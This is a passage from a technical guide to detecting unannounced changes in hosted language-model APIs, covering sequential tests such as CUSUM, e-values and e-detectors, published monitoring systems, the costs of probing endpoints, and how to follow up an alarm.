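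Even that guarantee requires the true mean and standard deviation. The 100 values in the running average come from 147 hours of responses, enough for only three non-overlapping comparisons. If the values happened to vary less than usual over those six days, the estimated standard deviation would be too small, and ordinary fluctuations could look extreme. The minimum of 1.0 probably prevents most of the resulting false alarms, though the exact share is unknown.

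A tester who copies the rule should leave at least the latest day of values out of the running average. If the 100 values included the current one, the rule could never raise an alarm at its limit of 12 standard deviations, because no value in a set of 100 can lie more than 9.95 standard deviations above the set's mean. Leaving out only the current value is not enough, because the statistic takes 24 hours to peak after a sudden change, and the rising values inflate the standard deviation. Even with no noise, the statistic would stay above the limit for only the first three hours.

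Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as an alternative they have not tried. Its main advantage would be detecting lasting shifts too small to push the statistic above 1.0, which their rule never flags. A tester could measure either method's false-alarm rate on a self-hosted model that serves realistic traffic and never changes.

### Drift, daily cycles and correlated answers

A monitor with a moving baseline can miss a slow change. Suppose the logprobs of an endpoint's listed tokens drift by 0.05 a day. Adjacent 24-hour windows then differ by only 0.05, far below the rule's minimum of 1.0. After 60 days the logprobs have moved by 3, so the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 20, but the rule has raised no alarm. A provider that moves traffic to a new model over several weeks could produce the same pattern. The remedy is to keep a fixed reference sample from the start and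 compare against it regularly, even if the main monitor uses a moving baseline.

*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) explains that a detector with a shorter memory reacts faster but is noisier and raises more false alarms. The paper's detector shortens its memory when new data stop resembling the past. This speeds up its response to sudden changes, but the new data then become the baseline. Its statistic, the average similarity among the remembered observations, can also return to its old value after a change. If the share of "Yes" answers to a yes-or-no prompt falls from 70% to 30% and the kernel counts exact matches, the statistic dips while the memory holds answers from before and after the change, then recovers completely.

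Daily cycles in load can push a CUSUM that runs on hourly scores toward a false alarm. If scores are 0.8 standard deviations above average during eight busy hours and 0.4 below it the rest of the time, a monitor with a slack of 0.5 climbs by 2.4 during every busy period, a third of the way to a threshold of 7.2. Estimated change points that keep falling at the same hour of the day are a warning sign. The tester can subtract the usual average for each hour, which takes several weeks of reference data to estimate, or feed the monitor one average per day, which delays detection.

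Correlation between successive scores causes more false alarms because a run of high scores looks like a lasting shift. If adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further observation between them, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be for independent scores. The CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 8,760 would then raise a false alarm about every hundred observations.

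The kernel methods have the same weakness. Wei and Xie argue that their formula for the delay still holds for weakly dependent data, but their formula for the average run length assumes independence. Cobb and colleagues also assume independent observations, and their simulation shuffles the reference sample, which destroys any correlation in it. If an endpoint's answers are correlated, the tester can build the artificial streams from whole days of reference data in their original order, then raise the threshold until false alarms are as rare as planned.

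## Tests that stay valid however often they are checked

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one even if the endpoint never changes. A tester who plans to accuse a provider may want a stronger guarantee, such as a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Ordinary tests don't stay valid when they are checked repeatedly. Suppose a tester collects a batch of answers every hour, reruns a test on all the data so far and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If the endpoint has not changed and the scores are normally distributed, the chance of a false alarm is 14% after five checks and 37% after 100. Each p-value is correct on its own, but the tester gets many chances to find a low one. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that with most common tests, a tester who keeps going is certain to get a false alarm eventually,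 which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

### Betting against "no change"

One solution is to measure evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the endpoint has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. The tester must choose each bet before seeing the next answer. On an unchanged endpoint, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence of a change. The tester raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for *α* = 0.05.

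Suppose an endpoint has always answered "heads" half the time, and the tester suspects that the rate has risen to 60%. The bettor stakes a fifth of their wealth on "heads" each time, so the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 after "heads" and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 after "tails". If the rate is still 50%, the average factor is exactly 1. If it has risen to 60%, the wealth takes about 150 answers to reach 20. (The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are the likelihood ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, the same ones whose logarithms CUSUM adds up.)

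Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if nothing has changed, the wealth *W<sub>t</sub>* has at most a probability *α* of ever reaching 1/*α*:

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{t\ge 0} W_t\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\le\alpha$$

The 5% limit holds because the bets are fair. Even if a bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the expected final wealth is still at most 1. If the bettor reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those runs alone would bring the average above 1. The limit covers every moment of the test, so the tester can check the wealth after each answer, stop early or continue for longer than planned.

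An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. An e-process is a sequence of e-values for which this also holds whenever the tester decides to stop. The second condition is stricter. Suppose a new bettor arrives every day with $1 and stakes it all on a one-in-20 chance of ending up with $20. The bettor's expected wealth is $1 every day, but a tester who watches for $20 has a 51% chance of seeing it within two weeks. Richter and colleagues define an e-process by the weaker condition, but their test meets the stricter one.

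A test that can be checked at any time does not necessarily need more samples. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin's rate of heads is 50% or 60%, with both error rates at about 5%. A test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses, while Abraham Wald's sequential test, which stops when the likelihood ratio rises to 20 or falls to 0.05, needs about 139 on average. If the true rate is 55%, the two tests report a change about equally often, but the sequential test's average rises to 235 tosses. A monitor usually has no lower stopping limit, so it saves samples only when there is a change to find.

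### Turning p-values into evidence

Many tests for endpoints, including MMD with reshuffling, produce p-values. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe functions called calibrators that convert a p-value into an e-value. A simple family is

$$e=\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

Setting *κ* = 0.5 gives *e* = 0.5/√*p*. If the model has not changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of *e* is exactly 1.

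A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. Two in a row multiply to 25, which passes the threshold of 20. A single p-value has to be 0.000625 or lower to pass it alone, so the conversion makes any one test much more cautious. Averaging the formula over all values of *κ* gives more credit to very small p-values and less to moderate ones:

| P-value | E-value with *κ* = 0.5 | E-value averaged over *κ* |
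|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 21 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 118 |

The tester must choose *κ* before seeing the p-value. For a p-value of 0.01, the best *κ* would give 8 instead of 5, but always picking the best *κ* afterwards would build up evidence of a change even on an unchanged endpoint. The tester may still learn from earlier p-values. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) describes a test that uses only those to pick a new calibrator at each step.

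The number of reshuffles also matters. With 999, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. At *κ* = 0.5 this gives an e-value of only 16, which is too low for a single check to raise an alarm from a starting wealth of 1. That would take at least 1,599 reshuffles. The averaged calibrator gives 21 for a p-value of 0.001, which is just enough for an alarm. The uncorrected p-value is unusable here because it can be zero, which gives an infinite e-value and an immediate alarm.

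### Richter and colleagues' test for behaviour scores

Richter and colleagues' test, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, bets directly on scores. It sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current model, then scores both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity. If *b<sub>t</sub>* is the baseline's score and *b*′<sub>*t*</sub> the current model's, the wealth becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

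The function *φ*, which acts as the bettor, is a small neural network. The tester trains it on all earlier pairs of scores to make the wealth grow as fast as possible, then freezes it before the next batch arrives. Its output must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 so that the wealth cannot become negative.

Suppose the tolerance *ε* is zero and the network has learned that the current model's answers are more toxic than the baseline's. It might assign 0.1 to a toxicity score of 0.05 and −0.3 to a score of 0.6. If the baseline scores 0.05 and the current model 0.6, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. If the scores are swapped, it is multiplied by 0.6. On an unchanged endpoint the two orders are equally likely, so the average factor is 1.

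The test allows for the tolerance, *ε*, by dividing the result of every bet by *e<sup>ε</sup>*. The distance between the two models is the largest average advantage that any allowed network could find. If this distance is at most *ε*, the expected value of the numerator is at most 1 + *ε*, which is never more than *e<sup>ε</sup>*, so the bettor still can't expect to gain. At the strict tolerance of 0.0038, this division reduces the wealth by a factor of 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the bettor has to win 45 times as much to raise an alarm.

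Richter and colleagues tested detection by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove their safety training. They saved ten checkpoints of each model during fine-tuning, ranging from close to the original to far from it. With *ε* = 0 and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the closest Llama checkpoints almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples to detect more distant ones.

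The false-alarm rate of under 5% in the same-model control comes from only 24 runs per model, each of up to 4,000 samples, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 4.2%. The result is consistent with the theory, but 24 runs are too few to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%.

They also reran the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 samples. It raised four false alarms in 72 runs, compared with one for the betting test. This is weak evidence that repeated looks are dangerous, since 160 looks at the 5% level should produce far more than four false alarms. A likely reason for the low count is that both samples came from the same prompts, which makes their scores more alike than the classical test assumes.

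The tolerance is hard to set because the distance is hard to measure. For two of the fine-tuned checkpoints, the estimated distance kept rising with more prompts until the set ran out. A tester should therefore estimate the effect of an acceptable change with about as much data as the test will use.

The result also depends on how much change is treated as acceptable. When the limit was the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt, the test separated Llama 3 8B from a specialist multilingual model of the same size in nearly all runs after 100 samples. With larger versions of both models, it found no difference in 600 samples, because worked examples helped the larger Llama much more and so made the limit over eight times as high.

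### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor, a system that combines p-values over time. It sends each prompt in a fixed set several times and collects 800 short answers, which form a behavioural fingerprint. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. For each prompt, the system computes the energy distance (the relative of MMD) between the new answers and a stored baseline, then adds up the distances. It calculates a p-value by reshuffling answers within each prompt.

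The system repeats the test every few hours and uses e-values to turn the sequence of p-values into a running measure of the evidence of a change. When this measure passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

To validate it, Leshin and colleagues hosted a model, took a few hourly fingerprints, then altered the model while the monitor kept running:

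| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 0.6B | 1 |
| Inference engine | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5 14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect. No single fingerprint was convincing, which shows the benefit of accumulating evidence. Each change produced exactly one alarm, but a few hours without alarms beforehand are little evidence of how often false alarms would occur over months.

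The description leaves out the number of reshuffles, the calibrator and the threshold. It also defines the p-value as the uncorrected fraction of reshuffles, so an occasional p-value of zero would raise a false alarm unless the system adjusts for it.

### The problem with reusing one baseline

Comparing every new fingerprint with the same baseline makes the p-values dependent, because a chance error in the baseline affects every later comparison, as it does with CUSUM.

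Multiplying e-values is safe if they are independent. Vovk and Wang show that it is also safe under the weaker condition that each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. Reusing a baseline violates this condition, because ten low p-values in a row suggest that the baseline is unusual and that the eleventh will be low too.

Reusing one baseline for every check can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose a test compares the average of one normally distributed score, the baseline is the same size as each new sample, and the tester calculates the wealth by multiplying the values of 0.5/√*p* from successive checks. If the baseline average is more than 1.41 standard errors from its true value, the wealth tends to grow at every check and will eventually pass any threshold. This happens with 16% of baselines, so the long-run chance of a false alarm is at least 16% instead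 of 5%, and raising the threshold only delays the alarm. If the baseline is ten times as large, this happens less than 1% of the time.

Leshin and colleagues cite general e-value methods but don't say how they handle the dependence, so it is unclear whether their system has this fault. A large baseline is the simplest of several protections.

The cleanest method is to use each reference answer only once, as Richter and colleagues do by generating a fresh pair of answers for every prompt. This works when the tester can run the published weights or when the provider still offers the old version. For a closed model, the tester would have to collect all the reference answers before the change, and a hundred checks of 800 requests each would need 80,000 of them.

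Vovk and Wang prove that averaging e-values, instead of multiplying them, is valid under any dependence between them. A tester who plans 100 checks can add up the e-values and raise an alarm if the total ever reaches 2,000, which is 100 times 20. But averaging severely reduces the test's power. Even if every check gave a p-value of 0.01, the total after 100 checks would be only 500.

A third approach is to calculate the dependence exactly, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) does for the ranks of new scores among a fixed set of reference scores. Nine reference scores divide the number line into ten gaps, and the first new score has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the top gap. If the first three new scores all land there, the gap is probably wider than expected, and the chance for the fourth is 4/13, or 31%. Basing the betting odds on 31%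 instead of 10% keeps the game fair despite the reused baseline. The 5% false-alarm limit is an average over possible baselines, so the rate for an unlucky baseline can be higher.

The tester can also keep the flawed evidence and correct the threshold by simulation. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) replaces 1/*α* with a threshold based on the highest wealth reached in runs where nothing changed. With 99 such runs, the tester raises an alarm if wealth in the real run exceeds the fifth-highest of their maximums, which happens at most 5% of the time if the endpoint is unchanged. Each simulated run must repeat the whole procedure, including a new baseline. For 100 checks of 800 requests, the simulations need about eight million requests, so the method is practical only with a small local model. The guarantee also ends after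 the planned number of checks.

### Old wealth and late changes

Even with independent p-values, a single bettor is also slow to detect a change that comes late. On an unchanged endpoint, multiplying by 0.5/√*p* typically shrinks the wealth by about 18% per check, because frequent small losses balance rare large gains. After 100 such checks, the wealth is typically about four billionths. If the endpoint then changes and every check gives a p-value of 0.01, the bettor needs 14 checks to reach 20, instead of the two it would have needed at the start.

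Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adding a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every check. If each check multiplies everyone's wealth by *e<sub>t</sub>*, the total is easy to update:

$$M_t=e_t\,(M_{t-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0$$

If the tester raises an alarm when the total wealth reaches *A*, the average run length (the expected number of checks before a false alarm) is at least *A*. The tester adds one unit of wealth at each check, so if nothing has changed, the expected total at the alarm is no more than the expected number of checks. That total is at least *A*, so the expected number of checks must be too.

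The tester can also track the richest bettor's wealth instead of the total, which replaces *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 1 with the larger of *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> and 1. If the factors are likelihood ratios, this is CUSUM without the logarithms. At the same threshold, the total always raises an alarm at least as early as the richest bettor's wealth does, so Shin and colleagues prefer the total when the tester can't fine-tune the threshold.

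A tester can also add new bettors and keep the stricter guarantee against any false alarm ever, by giving them shrinking stakes that add up to at most 1. The bettor who joins at check *j* could, for example, start with 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)). Late bettors then start almost penniless, so the delay grows with the date of the change, though only logarithmically. The table assumes typical losses before the change and a p-value of 0.01 at every check after it. For the last two methods, it follows the richest bettor:

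| Method | Guarantee | Delay if the change comes after 100 checks | After 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bettor, alarm at 20 | 5% chance of any false alarm ever | 14 checks | 122 checks |
| New bettors with shrinking stakes, alarm at 20 | 5% chance of any false alarm ever | 8 checks | 11 checks |
| New bettors with full stakes, alarm at 1,000 | Average of at least 1,000 checks between false alarms | 5 checks | 5 checks |

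The stricter guarantee is worth the delay for a public accusation or a fixed audit period. Someone who runs a monitor for years and can investigate an occasional false alarm will do better by controlling the run length.

E-detectors need few assumptions about the data. Shin and colleagues apply one to the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that no difference exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. Toxicity scores and refusal rates are bounded too, so a tester can monitor them the same way. Another version raises an alarm when two streams stop matching, which suits an endpoint and a local copy queried in parallel.

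### Learning what to bet on

A fixed score or distance can be insensitive to the change that actually happens. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published an e-detector whose bettor keeps revising its guess about what has changed. At each step the bettor estimates when a change might have occurred, trains a classifier to tell answers before that date from answers after it, and bets that the next answer will look like the later ones. If *f<sub>t</sub>* is the classifier's score and *Z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Z<sub>m</sub>* are reference answers, the return on the bet is

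$$r_t=f_t(X_t)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_t(Z_i)$$

The total wealth is then multiplied by 1 + *λr<sub>t</sub>*, where *λ* is the fraction staked.

This method also reuses its reference answers, so a chance error in their average score biases the later returns. Zhou and colleagues prove that the run length is correct in the limit of a large reference set, provided the bettor never trains on the reference answers. Thirty reference answers were enough in their experiments but may be too few for a very long run length, because a small bias then has more time to build up.

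They tried bettors that used embeddings, bettors that used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions about the text, and an ensemble of the two. In one test, they raised the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance from 52% to 88%. The question-based bettor detected this change fastest. It learned to use questions about ambiance and was only slightly slower than a monitor given the true shift in advance. In a test on bird photographs, where yellow bills or white crowns became more common, the ensemble was fastest.

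The third experiment used clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted in a rheumatology department in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive bettors detected the update much sooner than monitors with fixed scores, and this time the ensemble and the embedding-based bettor were the fastest. The questions still helped identify what had changed. They showed that clinicians had to restructure notes or delete redundant text less often after the update, which matched what many rheumatologists reported.

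The scribe data included clinicians' edits, so a change in how clinicians edited could also have raised an alarm. Sending fixed prompts to an API avoids that ambiguity. However, the method assumes that successive observations come from the same distribution, and answers to different prompts do not, so the tester should treat each complete round of prompts as one observation.

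## Paying for continuous probing

Every monitor needs a steady supply of new answers, and the tester pays for each one. The yearly cost for one endpoint is

$$\text{cost}=C\times m\times K\times\big(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}\big)$$

Here *C* is the number of checks per year, *m* the number of prompts and *K* the number of samples per prompt. Each request uses *t*<sub>in</sub> prompt tokens and *t*<sub>out</sub> output tokens, at prices *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub>. Output tokens usually cost four or five times as much as prompt tokens, so shortening the answers saves more than shortening the prompts.

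### The published figures on one basis

Chauvin and colleagues put the yearly cost of hourly sampling at $332 for the algebra questions from MMLU, $146 for MMD and $0.14 for logprob tracking. They assume $3 per million prompt tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which they call GPT-4.1 pricing. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives those rates for fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1, so the standard model may cost less, but this would hardly change the comparison between methods.

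These figures cover only one answer per prompt per hour. The MMD test, for example, uses 25 prompts with ten answers on each side, or 500 requests. These take about 29,000 prompt tokens and 20,000 output tokens in total, so each request uses about 58 prompt tokens and 40 output tokens and costs $0.00065. Sending 25 requests every hour for a year costs $143, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. A full test needs ten new answers per prompt, so running one every hour costs ten times as much, even if the reference sample is stored and reused.

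The published cost of B3IT, which monitors prompts whose top two answers are tied, already includes a full check. Chauvin and colleagues put that cost at $2.20 a year for getting three answers to each of five prompts every hour.

The last two columns of the table use current prices. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, costs $0.10 and $0.50 at OpenAI's standard rate.

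| Method | Requests per check | Published yearly cost | Full check every hour at $3/$12 | At $8/$40 | At $0.10/$0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU algebra questions | 1,000 | $332 | $3,320 | $9,100 | $114 |
| MMD | 250 | $146 | $1,460 | $4,500 | $57 |
| B3IT | 15 | $2.20 | $2.20 | $7 | $0.09 |
| Logprob tracking | 10 | $0.14 | $1.40 | $4.50 | $0.06 |

B3IT's published cost is 16 times that of logprob tracking, but only 1.6 times if both methods run a full check every hour. The $0.14 figure is realistic for a tester who can wait a day for an alarm, because the live version of logprob tracking sends one request an hour and compares 24-hour windows. Chauvin and colleagues collected 1.7 million responses from 189 endpoints this way, which would cost about $28 at the $3 and $12 rates.

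The $8/$40 column assumes that the model answers without reasoning first. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons first, so probing it costs much more than the column shows.

### Other published costs

DailyBench, a project by Jacob Phillips, ran a version of the HELM Lite benchmark on five models four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Each run of one model cost $0.25, or $365 per model per year, and hourly runs would have cost $2,190 per model per year. The total bill was only about $200, but the project was open-ended and covered just five models.

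B3IT costs less than the table's $2.20 on cheap endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints with average prices of $0.38 and $1.20 per million tokens, and calculated that hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year. With one or two prompt tokens per request, the formula gives less than half that. The difference corresponds to about seven prompt tokens per request, probably because providers also bill for the template they wrap around the user's text. At the $3 and $12 rates, seven prompt tokens would roughly double the cost of a one-token request.

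Stability Monitor, which looks for shifts in the meaning of short answers, sends 800 requests for each fingerprint. Leshin and colleagues give no price and describe the requests only as a few tokens each. If each request has 20 prompt tokens and five output tokens, a fingerprint costs about $0.10 at $3 per million prompt tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Taking one every four hours costs about $210 a year.

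A 200-request audit with *API-TAIL* costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes of GPU time. If a suitable GPU rents for $3 an hour, the GPU time adds $0.10 to $0.40, so scoring the answers can cost more than collecting them. Daily audits would then cost at most about $200 a year in total. Setting the threshold takes additional GPU time before the first audit and again for each new model.

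### Costs that the formula hides

Reasoning is the largest hidden cost, because providers bill it as output. Suppose a model priced at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens reasons for 200 tokens before each answer. An hourly B3IT check then costs about $1,060 a year instead of $7, and an hourly MMD test $22,000 instead of $4,500. The proportional increase is largest for the shortest tests, which are otherwise cheap because each answer is a single output token.

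Testers can avoid this with some models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra. It also tells developers to remove the temperature and logprob settings whenever reasoning is on, so a tester who can't turn it off can't use either of the cheap methods as designed. Setting a low output limit doesn't help either, because the reasoning can use it all up.

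In their survey of endpoints for B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues tried a plain request, then one with reasoning turned off, then reasoning budgets that doubled from 1 to 2,048 tokens, and kept the first setting that returned any text. On endpoints that show their reasoning, they compared the first word of that reasoning. They point out that a tester who has paid for the whole reasoning text could look for differences anywhere in it at no extra charge.

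Minimum output lengths have a similar effect. For example, OpenAI set a 16-token minimum for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, so the API rejected one-token requests. If every answer runs to 16 tokens, a request costs 12 times as much, and the cost of hourly B3IT checks rises from $2.20 to about $26 a year. But the minimum applies to the limit the tester sets, not to the length of the answer, so a prompt that reliably gets a one-word answer avoids most of the increase.

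OpenRouter accepts a temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 but ignores it without returning an error. A tester who asks for temperature zero there gets ordinary random sampling, so many prompts will look like ties when they are not, and B3IT will lose most of its sensitivity. Before paying for a year of checks, the tester should confirm that answers vary less at temperature zero than at 1.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send, add little to the cost of probing. When its combined traffic was high, OpenRouter sometimes refused B3IT's requests, but it did not charge for them, and the software retried after a pause. Direct accounts have generous limits. The lowest tier in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation allows 5,000 requests a minute, enough for a Stability Monitor fingerprint in ten seconds. The greater risk is to the data, because refusals cluster at busy times.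 A tester who skips failed requests will undersample the hours when a provider is most likely to switch to a lighter model.

Each real change to the model also makes the old reference sample obsolete, so the tester must collect a new one. For B3IT, finding new border inputs and sampling them cost only $0.0045 per endpoint at the prices of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues monitored. Methods that use long completions cost more to restart. A reference of 10,000 MMD completions costs about $6.50 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and about $21 at $8 and $40.

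Customers can reduce these bills by submitting requests in batches for later processing, for which OpenAI charges half price on GPT-6 Astra. But batch requests may run on different servers from ordinary ones, so a monitor that uses them could miss a fault that affects live users. They are safer for building a reference for later batch tests than for replacing an hourly probe.

### How often to check

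If checks are *h* hours apart, each has power *π*, and a change comes at a random moment, the average delay is

$$h\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

This assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently. For a change that B3IT always catches, hourly checks give an average delay of half an hour and cost $2.20 a year at prices of $3 and $12. Daily checks give an average delay of 12 hours and cost $0.09 a year, a saving of about $2 that is hardly worth the longer delay.

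The choice of how often to test matters more when each test is expensive. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and without reasoning, an MMD test of 250 completions costs $4,500 a year if it runs hourly, $188 if daily and $27 if weekly. If each test has a 77% chance of detecting a change, the average delay between the change and its detection is about 48 minutes with hourly tests, 19 hours with daily tests and 5.6 days with weekly tests.

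Temporary faults are another reason to check often. The faulty update to Grok's instructions in July 2025 stayed live for 16 hours. One quick check a day would miss a fault of that length a third of the time, however powerful the test.

Detecting a small change depends more on the total number of answers than on the number of checks. With hourly fingerprints, Stability Monitor took 18 hours to detect a small temperature change. With one fingerprint every four hours, it would take three days but use the same number of requests. Checking less often lowers the yearly bill but lengthens the detection delay in the same proportion.

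A tester with a fixed budget usually does best to spread small samples over the day and combine them with CUSUM or a similar method. Frequent sampling catches large changes quickly, and combining the samples eventually reveals changes too small to show in any one of them. A single large daily test is slower to detect sudden failures, and if it always runs at the same hour, it misses problems that appear only at other times.

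### A two-stage plan for ten endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using a cheap, sensitive probe to decide when to run a more thorough test. The plan below does this for ten endpoints that answer without reasoning and cost $3 and $12 per million tokens:

1. Every hour, send each endpoint its five border inputs three times. Raise a provisional alarm if the three answers agree on at least four of the five prompts.
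2. After a provisional alarm, send each border input 50 more times, spread over a few hours. Compare the answers with the stored reference, using a permutation test with a threshold of 0.0001.
3. If that test confirms the change, collect 50 completions for each of 25 prompts and compare them with completions from before the change, using MMD. Then find new border inputs and keep the new completions as the next reference.
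4. Once a month, run the MMD test on every endpoint anyway.

Step 2 is necessary because MMD is less sensitive than the probe, so confirming alarms with MMD alone would miss many small but real changes. Step 3 uses MMD to measure the size of the change in longer answers. The monthly test covers faults that may not affect the first token at temperature zero, such as a wrong sampling temperature.

The rule in step 1 is deliberately loose so that it catches more of the changes that break only some of the ties. Even if only three break, the average delay before a provisional alarm is under two hours. With evenly split ties and independent answers, the rule also gives a false alarm in one check out of 64, or about 1,370 a year across the ten endpoints. No one needs to look at them, because step 2 runs automatically and costs $0.004 each time. With its threshold of 0.0001, step 2 confirms a false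 alarm about once every seven years.

The number of real changes is harder to predict. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year by monitoring logprobs. At that rate, ten endpoints would have about nine suspected changes a year.

| Part of the plan | Requests in the first year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly probes | 1,314,000 | $22 |
| Follow-up on about 1,380 provisional alarms | 345,000 | $6 |
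| Finding border inputs at the start and after nine changes | 33,000 | $0.50 |
| MMD completions at the start and after nine changes | 24,000 | $16 |
| Monthly MMD tests | 150,000 | $98 |
| **Total** | **1,866,000** | **about $142** |

Running the same MMD test on all ten endpoints every hour would cost about $72,000 a year. The monthly tests account for more than two-thirds of the plan's cost, and running them quarterly would reduce the total to about $77. The false-alarm rate has little effect on the estimate. If correlated answers made provisional alarms five times as common, following them up would cost about $28 instead of $6. Template tokens could roughly double the cost of the hourly probes.

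The plan does not work for models that always reason. At $8 and $40 per million input and output tokens, with 200 reasoning tokens per request, the hourly probes alone would cost about $10,600 a year, and they would lose the sensitivity that justifies them. For ten such endpoints, a weekly MMD test of 250 completions costs about $1,300 a year, but it can take several days to detect even a large change.

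## Following up an alarm, and what monitoring of live APIs has found

An alarm means that an endpoint's answers have probably shifted by more than chance would explain. It doesn't show what caused the shift or whether the answers got worse. For example, logprob tracking flagged a free endpoint for the model DeepHermes 3, hosted by Chutes, where only the text of the tokens had changed and the probabilities had stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. The method matches tokens by their text, so it treated the relabelled tokens as new ones. A tester can catch this by sorting the logprobs by size and comparing them without their labels.

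It makes sense to begin the follow-up with the cheapest checks and to pay for a full evaluation only if they support the alarm.

### Repeat the test on fresh samples

A tester needs new answers to confirm an alarm, because the answers that raised it were singled out for being unusual. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 checks, five of which follow a real change. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the monitor raises about four true alarms and ten false ones, so only 29% of its alarms are real. If the tester repeats the test on new answers after each alarm, about 97% of the alarms confirmed by the second test are real.

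An unlucky reference sample could cause a false alarm in both the first test and the repeat, so the repeat should use reference answers that were not used in the first test, if the tester has saved any.

If a repeat test finds nothing, the first alarm may still have been correct, because the fault may have ended. The tester should repeat the test at once and again a day later, and save every response with its time. In their live trial of B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance from the reference answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule excludes brief flukes, but it would also have excluded a fault as short as the 16-hour Grok update.

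### Test the same model at another provider

If several companies host the model, the tester can run the same test on another company's endpoint, comparing each endpoint with its own earlier answers. Comparing the two endpoints only with each other is less useful, since they may have differed all along. If both have shifted, that suggests a shared cause, such as the tester's own software or the gateway that forwards the requests. If only one has shifted, the cause probably lies with that provider.

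With more than two providers, the tester can look for one whose answers differ from the rest. Leshin and colleagues measure the distance between each provider's answers and the pooled answers of all the others, then divide it by the median distance across providers. This ratio would miss a change that reached every provider at the same time.

Gateways cause some faults themselves. When Brand and Denain compared providers in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the gateway OpenRouter did not pass the right reasoning-effort setting to Amazon Bedrock, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels of effort. Sending the same requests directly to the provider would show whether the gateway is at fault.

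### Check the changelog and ask the provider

On 29 January 2026, Together AI began answering requests for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 with Ministral 3 14B, a newer model with twice as many weights. B3IT detected the change, and Chauvin and colleagues traced it to an entry in the company's changelog. According to Together AI's *Deprecations* page, the company redirects an old name to an "upgrade" after three days' notice if the new model belongs to the same lineage and behaves much like the old one. The change was public, but a customer who missed the notice would have received the new model while still requesting the old one.

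Changelogs can also be out of date. The same page lists DeepSeek V3.1 as the active replacement for two older DeepSeek models, but its removal table shows that Together AI withdrew V3.1 from its shared servers on 14 May 2026. The list of redirects has no dates, so a tester who may need to date a change should regularly save copies of the page.

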